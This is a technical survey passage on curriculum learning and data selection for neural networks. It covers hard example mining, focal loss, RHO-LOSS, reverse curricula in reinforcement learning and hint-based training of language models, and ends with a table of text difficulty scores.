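Bandits are again being used to train language models, for example in Self-Evolving Curriculum (2025). *Progressive Mastery* also measures difficulty by the model's own performance. The self-paced threshold is harder to apply to reinforcement learning with GRPO, because a problem that the model always solves produces no update. A rule that favors the problems a model handles best would therefore select the ones it learns least from.

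## Experiments that put hard examples first

Unlike self-paced learning, which trains on the examples a model fits best, hard example mining trains on those the model gets most wrong. Hard example mining does this because examples the model already handles produce almost no gradient, so training on them changes the model very little.

If a yes-or-no classifier gives probability q to the correct answer, the usual loss is −log q, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's raw score has size 1 − q. The gradient therefore has size 0.9 for a badly wrong example with q = 0.1, which is 90 times the 0.01 for an example with q = 0.99.

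Most methods that prioritize hard examples reselect them at every step using the current model's loss, whereas an anti-curriculum usually sorts the data once.

### Mining and focal loss in object detection

The idea has had most success in object detection, where a network has to find and name the objects in a photograph. The network checks a large number of candidate regions, and nearly all of them are background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, changed how such a network chooses its training regions:

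1. Take two images, which have about 4,000 candidate regions between them.
2. Compute the current loss on every region.
3. Where regions overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest loss, so that a single mistake does not count several times.
4. Update the network on the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each image.

Shrivastava and colleagues raised mean average precision on a standard test from 67.2 to 69.9 by training on hard regions instead of regions chosen at random within limits set by hand. When they trained on 2,048 regions at a time, easy and hard together, with a retuned learning rate, the score was 68.7, so more than half of the gain did not depend on leaving easy regions out. The images still arrived in random order, so the method mainly changes the mix of regions in each batch.

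Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the regions and reduced the loss on the easy ones instead. Their detector scores about 100,000 locations per image. The focal loss is

FL = −(1 − q)^γ · log q

where γ sets how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary loss. At γ = 2, which worked best, a location with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, and its loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001. A location with q = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.81, and its loss falls only from 2.30 to 1.87. If an image has 10,000 locations of the easy kind and ten of the hard kind, the easy ones supply 98% of the ordinary loss but only 36% of the focal loss.

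On a harder benchmark, focal loss raised average precision to 34.0, from 31.1 with a loss that only rebalanced objects against background. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best online mining setting. As with mining, the gain comes from changing how much each location counts, since neither method changes the order of the images.

Focal loss gives easy examples less weight. Lin and colleagues note that this is the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers, as does the capped loss behind self-paced learning. Discounting easy examples makes sense if the high-loss examples are rare objects, while capping the loss makes sense if they are mostly wrong labels.

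### Importance sampling

Mining changes the objective that the network minimizes, because skipped regions no longer count. Importance sampling draws some examples more often but keeps the objective the same. If a training set has N examples and the program draws example i with probability Pᵢ, it multiplies that example's gradient by 1/(N·Pᵢ). An example drawn ten times as often as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much each time, so the average update stays the same. Only the noise in the updates changes, and it is lowest when Pᵢ is proportional to the size of example i's gradient.

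Suppose four examples have gradients of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6, which average 1. Drawing one example uniformly never gives a gradient close to 1. If the examples are instead drawn with probabilities of 0.025, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.9, the reweighted gradient is exactly 1 on every draw. The gradients of a real network point in many different directions, so this sampling reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

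Measuring an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) therefore uses the loss instead, which takes less computation, and *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) derives an upper bound on the gradient size that is easier to compute. The sampling probabilities have to change throughout training because the importance of each example changes with the model.

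Importance sampling keeps each example's total weight the same on average, so any gain comes from less noisy updates, not from a composition effect in the usual sense.

### When a high loss means a bad label

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, distinguish three reasons an example may have a high loss. The model may not have learned it yet, its label may be wrong or ambiguous and so impossible to predict from the rest of the data, or it may be an outlier unlike anything the model is likely to see at test time. Training on high-loss examples helps only in the first case.

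Their method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss), starts from the question of which example would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model trained on it. Bayes' rule and a few approximations turn the answer into a subtraction:

score = (loss under the current model) − (loss under a model trained only on held-out data)

The held-out model is not trained on the example, so it can predict the label only if the label follows from patterns in other data. A small, inaccurate held-out model is enough. At each step, the method draws a large random batch, scores each example and trains on the top-scoring tenth. The losses in this table are invented to show how the score works.

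| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Outlier | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Hard example mining would first pick a mislabelled example, and a rule that favours low loss would pick one the model has already learned. RHO-LOSS picks an example the model has not yet learned but can.

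Mindermann and colleagues compared these rules on image classification. The table shows final accuracy in percent. In the rows with noise, they gave random labels to 10% of the training images.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Lowest held-out loss | Largest gradient, reweighted | Uniform sampling | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 60 | 89 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 28 | 62 | 84 | 85 | 91 |
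| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 43 | 55 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 4 | 43 | 48 | 50 | 60 |
| Clothing photographs from the web | 65 | 48 | 70 | 70 | 72 |

Training on the highest-loss images collapsed when some labels were wrong, because the rule kept selecting the mislabeled images. Importance sampling performed much like uniform sampling, because its reweighting stops a wrong label from counting more than any other. Always choosing the images with the lowest held-out loss also did badly, because it repeats images the network has already learned.

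In the CIFAR tests, RHO-LOSS had an advantage over the other methods because its second model had trained on half of the images, which they never used. This probably does not explain the whole gain, since Mindermann and colleagues found similar speedups when they trained the second model without extra data.

Counting only updates also makes RHO-LOSS look more efficient than it is. On the clothing photographs, it needed about 18 times fewer updates than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, but only 2.7 times less computation, because it scores ten images for every one it trains on. *No Train No Gain* (2023) re-tested RHO-LOSS on language models and, in its main results, counted the computation used for scoring but not the computation used for the held-out model.

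At the start of training, a classifier with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, so the RHO-LOSS score depends only on the held-out loss and the method selects the easiest images first. Once the network has learned them, their scores fall to zero and harder images move to the top.

The same subtraction can select single tokens. A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so training can count only the tokens with the highest scores. The digits of a random phone number are left out because both models have a high loss on them. The next step of a proof is counted if the held-out model can predict it and the current model cannot. This selection changes which tokens the model trains on but not the order of the documents.

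### Which examples to keep

Data pruning removes examples before training and shuffles the rest, so any gain comes from which examples remain, not from their order. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that the choice between keeping easy or hard examples should depend on how much data there is.

One analysis used a single-layer teacher-student model in which the teacher divides the inputs with a flat boundary. Easy examples lie far from the boundary and show roughly where it runs, while hard examples lie close to it and fix its exact position. When there are few examples per parameter, the student has not yet learned the rough position, so keeping the easy examples works best. When there are many, the easy examples are redundant and keeping the hard ones works best. The best choice switched in the same way for an image classifier trained on subsets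 of CIFAR-10.

Without pruning, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the fraction pruned grows with the size of the original dataset, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, but only if the examples are ranked accurately. In practice, a briefly trained probe network ranks them, and its decision boundary differs from the teacher's. If the two boundaries are 10° apart and data is plentiful, keeping less than 24% of the data doesn't improve the student further. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

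Real difficulty scores are much less reliable than the teacher's. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Only a few made it possible to discard a sizeable share of the images and still match full training, and the best removed about 20%. The theory also assumes that every label is correct, but the hardest examples in a real dataset include mislabeled and unusual ones.

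### The hardest tenth in GRPO

With GRPO, a problem that the model always solves produces no update, so easy problems should be especially wasteful. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested this on grade-school mathematics in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They sampled five answers to each training problem from the untrained model, ranked the problems by success rate, and trained on a tenth of them. Every condition used the same number of updates and attempts. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

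| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

For the first three models, training on the hardest problems gave results 22 to 31 points higher than training on the easiest, but only one to five points higher than training on a random tenth. Most of the gap between hardest and easiest therefore comes from the harm of training only on easy problems. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker, so it could still learn from even its easiest problems, and the choice of problems mattered little.

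Pikus and colleagues attribute the pattern to the share of updates in which some attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed. For Qwen3-4B this share was 34% on the hardest problems and under 4% on the easiest. The model can still solve some of the problems ranked hardest. If it solves a problem one time in five, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the problem will look unsolvable in the ranking. If the model could never solve the hardest tenth, it would learn nothing from those problems under GRPO, and the result would reverse.

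The subsets were fixed, so this result reflects which examples the model trained on, not their order. The evidence on harder problems is very thin. The model trained on the hardest tenth scored 40% on a set of 15 competition questions, against 33% for the untrained model, a difference of one question. As it stands, the method saves training time. It does not save annotation, as Pikus and colleagues claim it does, because ranking problems by success rate requires a correct answer for every problem in the pool.

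### Hardest-first order in translation

Most of these experiments change which examples influence training, but some machine translation experiments test order directly. In *Curriculum Learning and Minibatch Bucketing in Neural Machine Translation*, Kocmi and Bojar (2017) trained an English-to-Czech system on 48.6 million sentence pairs for one epoch. Their curriculum started with short sentences and mixed in longer ones, but used each sentence exactly once, so the system saw the same data as the shuffled baseline. It scored up to about one BLEU point higher than the baseline's 14.25.

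They then reversed the best schedule, so that training began with sentences of every length and ended with only short ones. The reversed schedule did better early on, but translation quality dropped sharply as the long sentences ran out, because the system had adapted to producing short translations. The result counts against the reversed order, though it reflects recency as much as difficulty. Each condition was also run only once.

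Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with a reversed schedule that keeps the hard sentences while adding easier ones. Two combinations succeeded at both learning rates. One ran hardest first, and the other ran easiest first but added a second copy of the hardest group at the end, so the experiment gives little reason to favour either order.

*Curriculum Learning for Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that starting with the sentences most similar to the target subject matter beat the reverse order in five of seven comparisons, but its ranking measured similarity rather than difficulty. On images, Wu and colleagues found no benefit from hardest-first training. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that one reason hardest-first training sometimes wins is that the training settings are badly chosen, as its success indicates in their model.

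### Two kinds of difficulty

The advice to start with easy examples and the advice to focus on hard ones can both be right, because they measure difficulty differently. Theorems by Weinshall and colleagues imply that "easy" should mean low loss under an ideal model and "hard" should mean high loss under the current one. RHO-LOSS combines the two measures by subtracting an estimate of the ideal model's loss from the current model's loss.

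The distinction between loss under the current model and loss under a trained reference model matters most when labels are wrong, since mislabeled examples have a high loss under both. In object detection, the high-loss regions were mostly learnable, so mining by current loss worked. On CIFAR-100 with noisy labels, many high-loss examples were not learnable, and accuracy fell to 4%. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the teacher labels every example correctly, including those right beside its boundary, so an example can be hard without being mislabeled. A single difficulty score from a trained reference model may therefore mix mislabeled examples, which are never valuable, with correctly labeled examples near the boundary, which are valuable when data are plentiful.

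An experiment could separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Corrupt a known share of the labels, and train a reference model on separate data to estimate the ideal loss.
2. Train networks that select examples by low reference loss, by high current loss, by the difference between the two, and at random. Give each the same number of updates and its own tuned learning rate.
3. Record the exact sequence of examples that each network used.
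4. Shuffle each sequence and train a new network on it.

The shuffled runs would separate the effect of the examples' order from the effect of which examples were chosen. Training a differently initialized network on the unshuffled sequence would then test whether examples have to be selected based on the current model. If the gain remained, a fixed schedule would work as well without scoring examples during training.

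## Reinforcement learning experiments that move the start or the goal

When rewards are sparse, the training schedule can determine whether a reinforcement learner learns anything. Researchers have built such schedules by moving the starting point of each attempt, moving the goal, or generating new environments. Others have applied the same idea to language models by giving them the beginning of a known solution.

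### Twenty steps from the reward

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, analyse a toy task called the blind cliff walk. The learner starts at one end of a row of positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other sends it off the cliff, ending the attempt. The only reward is at the far end, and what the learner finds out at one position doesn't help it choose at the others.

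Suppose the reward is 20 steps away and each random action has a one-half chance of ending the attempt. A learner that acts at random then reaches the reward about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. The average attempt lasts about two steps, so the learner needs about two million steps to see its first reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

Now suppose the learner starts one step from the reward. It succeeds half the time and quickly learns the last action. When the start moves back to two steps away, the learner has to guess only the new action, so it again succeeds half the time. The same happens at each of the 20 stages. If every stage takes ten attempts, the learner needs 200 attempts to learn the whole walk. An attempt from k steps away lasts k steps if the first guess is right and one step if it is wrong, so the 200 attempts take about 1,150 steps in total.

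With the reward 40 steps away, the learner that always starts at the beginning needs about two trillion steps, and the other needs about 4,300. The first number grows exponentially with the distance, and the second grows roughly with the square of the distance. Salimans and Chen confirmed both patterns with a standard learning algorithm, using 20 random seeds.

A third learner could start each attempt at a random position throughout training. One attempt in 20 would begin one step from the reward, so this learner would soon master the last action, then the one before it, and so on. It would need at most about 200 attempts per stage, or 4,000 in all. That is 20 times as many as with the moving start but far fewer than a million, so most of the gain in this task comes from including easy starts, which is a composition effect.

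The order of the starts also matters in the toy task. If a learner trained on the moving schedule's 200 starts in shuffled order, most of its attempts would begin far from the reward before it knew the steps in between, and it would probably master only the last few steps.

### Starting near the goal

Schedules that begin near the goal and work backwards are called reverse curricula. Narvekar and colleagues trace them to a robotics method by Asada and colleagues, "learning from easy missions". Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the idea for simulated robots. Their method works as follows:

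1. Take one state in which the task is already complete, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg.
2. From the current set of starts, take random actions for 50 time steps at a time and record the states that the robot passes through.
3. Train the policy on 200 of these new starts, together with 100 starts saved from earlier rounds.
4. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 2.

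The 10% limit removes starts that are still too hard to give a useful signal, and the 90% limit removes starts the policy has mastered. The saved starts protect against forgetting. The method finds new starts by taking random actions because randomly changing a robot arm's joint angles can put the arm inside another object.

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on two mazes and two tasks for an arm with seven joints. In one arm task, the robot had to put a tight-fitting ring on a 15 cm peg, starting up to 40 cm away. In the other, it had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it forward and turn it back. The reward came only on completion.

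When training episodes started at positions drawn uniformly from all feasible ones, the policy succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. It had learned to finish only from positions very close to the goal. The policy trained with the reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant positions.

The uniform baseline included easy starts. In the collection of ring starts that Florensa and colleagues built for evaluation, 5,660 of 39,530 already had the ring on the peg. Easy starts made the whole cliff walk learnable in the toy calculation, but in the ring task the agent did not go on to learn from them how to succeed from starts farther away.

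Results from one of the mazes suggest a reason. Early in training, a uniform batch contained only a few successes, often from the same side of the goal. The policy then learned to move from every position in the direction that worked from that side. A neural network uses the same parameters for all positions, so learning at one can worsen its behavior at another, which cannot happen in the toy task.

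Florensa and colleagues also tested expanding from all previous starts instead of only those in the 10–90% band. This version learned more slowly than the full method but still beat uniform starts, so both the outward expansion and the choice of starts helped. They also tried rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal. This made little difference on the ring task but considerably worsened performance on the key task, where distance to the goal is a poor guide to the right movements.

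The method assumes that the experimenter can place the learner in any state, knows one state in which the task is complete, and can get from the goal to every start, and back, by random actions. The last assumption fails if the task involves something irreversible. For example, a robot learning to crack eggs would never get the right starts, because random actions will not make a broken egg whole.

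The expansion also spreads starts from the goal in every direction, so if the starts that matter are far away on one side, much of the training uses starts on the other sides. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that the generated starts can be biased, which makes the policy overfit or slows the expansion. They trained several learners in parallel, each with a policy and a "critic" that estimates future reward, and periodically swapped the critics. This improved final performance and convergence.

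### One demonstration of a video game

Salimans and Chen applied the reverse schedule to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder to reach the first key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

They recorded one demonstration of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. At first, training attempts started near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score for the remaining part of the game, they moved the starting point a little earlier. By the end of training, the agent was playing the game from the beginning.

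The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration and 41,098 for the best earlier method. Because it learned from the game's score rather than by copying the demonstration, it could find improvements, such as collecting extra diamonds. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames. Salimans and Chen had the resources for only one such run, so the result does not show how reliably the method works.

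The score also reflects skill on one nearly fixed path through a deterministic game. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when it had to repeat its previous action on a random quarter of frames. That was still higher than earlier published results under such disturbances, but the drop shows limited generalization even within the game the agent had trained on.

Salimans and Chen compare their method with an earlier one that also restarted the game from states in a demonstration but did not move the start gradually backwards. They found the gradual movement "vitally important" for getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried moving the start on a fixed schedule and found that difficult games needed a schedule that responded to the agent's success. Both findings support the idea that order matters, but Salimans and Chen give no numbers for either.

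The method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The agent rarely reaches exactly the states in the demonstration, so it has to generalize to similar ones. It did this much less well in those games, possibly because their images are harder to interpret. Salimans and Chen also found no training settings that worked for the full schedule. If the agent acted too randomly, it made too many mistakes to reach the required score, and if it acted too predictably, it stopped discovering alternatives.

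### Goals of intermediate difficulty

A schedule can also keep the start fixed and change the goal. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach many positions. Their method generates goals of intermediate difficulty, which the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. Almost any lower limit below 25% and upper limit above 75% worked equally well.

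Such goals are hard to find because the set changes after every update. The method, Goal GAN, trains two extra neural networks. A discriminator learns to tell goals of intermediate difficulty from the rest, and a generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator puts in the intermediate group. The generator starts by copying positions that the untrained policy visits, since these are easy to reach. Each round of training takes two thirds of its goals from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, again to prevent forgetting.

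In the main tests, a four-legged robot had to reach any point in an open area or in a U-shaped maze. Goal GAN learned faster than all the baselines. Uniform sampling did very poorly because most of its goals were impossible or too hard for the current policy, which learned nothing from attempting them. A reward for getting closer to the goal made the robot stand still, since moving often lowered its score.

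In a third environment, a maze with several paths, the policy could reach 1.4% of the area after the first round of training, 53% after ten rounds and 98% after 100. A version of the generator that imitated all previous goals, regardless of difficulty, did worse than the full method. Only about 20% of the goals in the U-shaped maze were of intermediate difficulty, but this share held steady as the policy improved.

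Impossible goals become a bigger problem as more numbers are needed to describe each goal. In a simple test environment, a fifth of all goals were reachable when each was described by two numbers, and less than a thousandth with six. Uniform sampling performed worse with each added number. Goal GAN's performance declined less because its generator learned to stay within the reachable region. Narvekar and colleagues describe another solution, in which a "judge" model predicts the reward the learner would get on a proposed goal.

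Goal GAN is designed to achieve a high average success rate over all reachable goals. If only one distant goal matters, training on all the others may be wasteful, and the method doesn't steer its training goals towards that one.

### Learning from missed goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that changes the goal after an attempt ends. If a robot pushes a box to the wrong place, the attempt is still an example of how to reach that place. The method stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal the robot actually achieved, and trains on both.

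In the simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay", the learner has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. Suppose it starts at 00000, is asked for 11010, and flips bits 1, 3, 3, 5 and 2. It ends at 11001 and earns no reward for success. The method then relabels the attempt by storing it with 11001 as the goal, which makes the same five flips a success. The learner solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. There are about 10¹⁵ possible targets for a 50-bit string.

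Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. When the reward was based on distance to the goal, neither version solved any task. Relabelling still helped when every attempt had the same goal, but the robot learned faster with varied goals.

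Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the achieved goals start out as ones random actions can reach and get harder as the policy improves. The method needs a way to identify which goal any given state satisfies and an algorithm that can learn from actions aimed at a different goal, but it doesn't need to place the learner in chosen states. GRPO trains on the current model's own attempts at the question it was given, so relabelling does not fit it directly.

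Relabelling worked best when it added four or eight achieved goals for every original one, chosen from later in the same attempt. With more than eight, performance fell because the original goals made up too little of the training data.

The pick-and-place task shows that mixing easier cases into the training data can help even without ordering them by difficulty. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues could train the robot only by starting half of the attempts with the box already in its grip. They later found that this was unnecessary if some goals were in the air and others were on the table, where they are easier to reach.

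### Two agents that set each other tasks

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) uses two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes a task and Bob attempts it. Alice earns more when Bob takes longer than she did, so she does best by proposing tasks that are easy for her but hard for Bob. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder tasks. Neither agent needs an external reward, so the pair can learn to control an environment before anyone gives them a real goal.

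The weakness of self-play is that Alice can stop exploring. In a maze test in Florensa and colleagues' reverse-curriculum study, self-play did very poorly because Alice often got stuck proposing the same poor starts. In the Goal GAN tests, self-play beat uniform sampling but not Goal GAN. The plots from those tests also overstate its efficiency, because they leave out the attempts used to train Alice, which were as many as those used to train Bob.

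### Generating and replaying levels

Many simulated environments can generate endless new levels, such as mazes with different walls. Training usually samples these levels at random, although the current policy can learn little from many of them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores each level by how much the agent might still learn from it and replays high-scoring levels more often.

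The score comes from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the reward an agent predicted and what it then found:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the predicted future reward from state s, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. If V(s) is 0.2, r is 0 and V(s′) is 0.7, the error is 0.5. Large errors suggest that the agent has not yet learned the level.

A score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, so it goes out of date. The method therefore gives extra weight to levels that the agent has not played for a while. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses the same scheme, gives the probability of replaying level i as

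P(i) = (1 − τ)·(priority of i / sum of priorities) + τ·(staleness of i / sum of staleness)

The priority is based on the score, the staleness is the number of levels sampled since level i was last played, and τ sets the balance between them. Suppose three levels have priorities of 6, 3 and 1 and a staleness of 1, 2 and 7. With τ = 0, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. With τ = 0.3, they become 45%, 27% and 28%, so the third level, which has gone unplayed the longest, is sampled almost three times as often.

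Jiang and colleagues tested level replay on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels, and measured performance on levels the agent had never seen. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports significantly better generalization on 10 of the 16 games. Combined with the previous best method, level replay raised the test score by more than 76% over standard training. The test levels came from the same generators as the training levels, so this measures generalization to new levels rather than to harder ones.

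The scoring rule produced an easy-to-hard order that nobody had specified. It also changed how often the agent saw each level, so the comparison with uniform sampling does not show how much of the gain came from the order. Choosing levels by high error has the same weakness as choosing examples by high loss in hard example mining, because a level with a partly random outcome could keep a high score after the agent has learned all it can from it.

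Other methods create levels instead of only choosing among them. PAIRED trains a level generator alongside two learners and rewards the generator when one learner does much better than the other. Neither learner can solve an impossible level, so the generator gets no reward for making one, which discourages unreachable goals. ACCEL starts from simple levels and makes small edits to those where the learner could still do better, so levels gradually become more complex. Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, varies physical properties of a simulation, such as friction. It widens the range of a property when the policy does well at the edge of the current range and narrows it when the policy does badly there.

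### Starting a language model partway through a solution

Reverse curricula need an environment that can restart from any point, which is easy to arrange for a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's state while it writes an answer as the prompt plus the text so far, with each new token added to the end. A training program can therefore start the model halfway through a solution by giving it the first half of the text.

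R3 (2024) trains language models on reasoning problems. It divides a known solution into steps and at first asks the model to write only the last part. It then moves the start back, as Salimans and Chen did when training their game-playing agent, until the model solves the problem from the beginning.

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds the first part of a solution to the question as a hint. Their argument for why this helps also applies to the cliff walk. If a solution has two halves and the model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts, it gets both right once in a million. With the first half given, it succeeds once in a thousand. The argument holds only if the model can sometimes produce the hint unaided, because it will have to once the hint is removed.

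Li and colleagues began with 220,000 mathematics problems that had solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and kept the 26,000 that were hardest for a small model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in two stages, giving it 50% of the solution as a hint for 100 steps and 25% for the next 1,900, and evaluated it without hints. This is closer to what psychologists call scaffolding than most curricula are, because the problem stays the same while the help decreases. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

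| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.1% |
| No hints, 2,000 steps | 60.4% |
| 50% hints throughout, 2,000 steps | 60.3% |
| 50% then 25% hints, 1,100 steps | 61.1% |
| 50% then 25% hints, 2,000 steps | 63.3% |

Most of the ten-point improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on hard problems. The two-stage schedule added about three points. It also reached the same accuracy as training without hints in nearly half the steps. Hints at a constant 50% added nothing.

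Li and colleagues did not train a model with 25% hints throughout, so their results, which seem to favor fading the hints, do not show whether the first 100 steps mattered. Their measurements suggest that the second stage was only slightly easier than having no hints. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 problems without hints, 3,155 with 25% hints and 143 with 50% hints. A final stage without hints brought no further gain.

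### When easy problems hold back hard ones

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) first tested whether easy problems could replace hints. They gathered hard mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained it with GRPO on 256 of them, alone or mixed with easier problems. With the mixture, the model improved quickly on the easy problems. It also improved on the hard ones at first, but then levelled off below the performance it reached when trained on hard problems alone.

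A smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem showed the same pattern. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when it also trained on an unrelated easy problem than when it trained on the hard one alone, even when Qu and colleagues counted only the attempts at the hard problem. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but they describe its effect inconsistently, as a slight speed-up in one place and a slowdown in another.

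They attribute the pattern to "ray interference", the tendency of reinforcement learning to improve fastest where it already succeeds. If a single parameter sets a problem's success rate p through an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the slope of p is p(1 − p). That slope is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so the gradient from the easier problem is about 200 times as large. If both problems depend on the same parameters, the updates mostly improve performance on the easier one.

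POPE replaces the unrelated easy problems with easier versions of the hard ones. For each hard problem, it gives the untrained model openings of different lengths from a known solution and picks the shortest one that lets the model succeed at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on an equal mixture of problems with and without these openings. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The hard problems are the ones used in training, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

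| Training data | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, any of 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with openings | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
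| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with openings | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut one-attempt accuracy on the hard training problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, and adding the openings brought it back to 14.0%. But the same easy problems raised the AIME score by 12 points. With the easy problems included, the openings added almost nothing on AIME and 3.4 points on HMMT, which is usually considered harder.

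These gains come from what was in the training data, not the order in which it was presented. POPE keeps each opening fixed and has no schedule, and the mixtures of easy and hard problems were not ordered either. The stalled progress on hard problems is therefore evidence against mixing in unrelated easy ones, but Qu and colleagues did not test training on the easy problems first and the hard ones afterwards.

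A model trained with POPE learns to solve problems without the opening, even though it never has to write one in training. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so they practise parts of the opening while continuing from it. When they instructed the model not to repeat or refer to the opening, it did better on problems with openings and worse on those without, as this explanation predicts. They think this is also why a fixed opening is enough for POPE, whereas *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, which used models that give short answers, had to adjust the opening's length.

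A known solution helps in this way only if the model uses it as a starting point. When Qu and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the full solutions instead, its one-attempt accuracy on the hard problems was 2.0%, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks final answers needs only the answer to each problem, but the three language-model methods, R3, QuestA and POPE, also need a worked solution from a person or a stronger model. They can therefore help a model learn to solve problems that someone has already solved, but they have no starting point for unsolved problems. Qu and colleagues say that the opening of a solution may not be enough if the model lacks the knowledge to finish it.

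## Experiments on ordering pretraining text by difficulty

Every token of pretraining text supplies a training target, so pretraining does not need a curriculum to get learning started, unlike reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, which sometimes does. A curriculum could still make pretraining faster or change what the model learns.

### One pass through the text

Image classifiers usually train on each picture many times. Language models usually train on most of their text once, because new text is plentiful and repeating old text is less efficient (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*). Each document then affects the model at only one point in training, so its position could matter more. Wu and colleagues also found that easiest-first training on clean images helped only in short runs.

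A single pass also makes the effect of order easier to study. If a sorted run and a shuffled run each use every document in a fixed collection once, any difference in their results comes from the order, though the cause may be another property that the sorting changed along with difficulty.

A training run sorted strictly from easy to hard ends on the hardest text, which may also be the lowest in quality, and the model does not see the easy text it has forgotten again.

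### Scoring text

Text doesn't come with difficulty labels, so researchers calculate scores from its surface features or from a model's response to it.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of words or tokens |
| Word frequency | How common the words are, on average |
| Age of acquisition | Average age at which people learn the words |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Readability, from sentence length and syllables per word |
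| Lexical variety | How long a text runs before its words start to repeat (MTLD), or how many different verbs it uses |
| Fertility | Average number of tokens per word |
| Compression ratio | How much a compression program can shrink the text |
| Perplexity | How poorly a reference model predicts the text |
| Influence | How much training on the text helps a model predict other texts |

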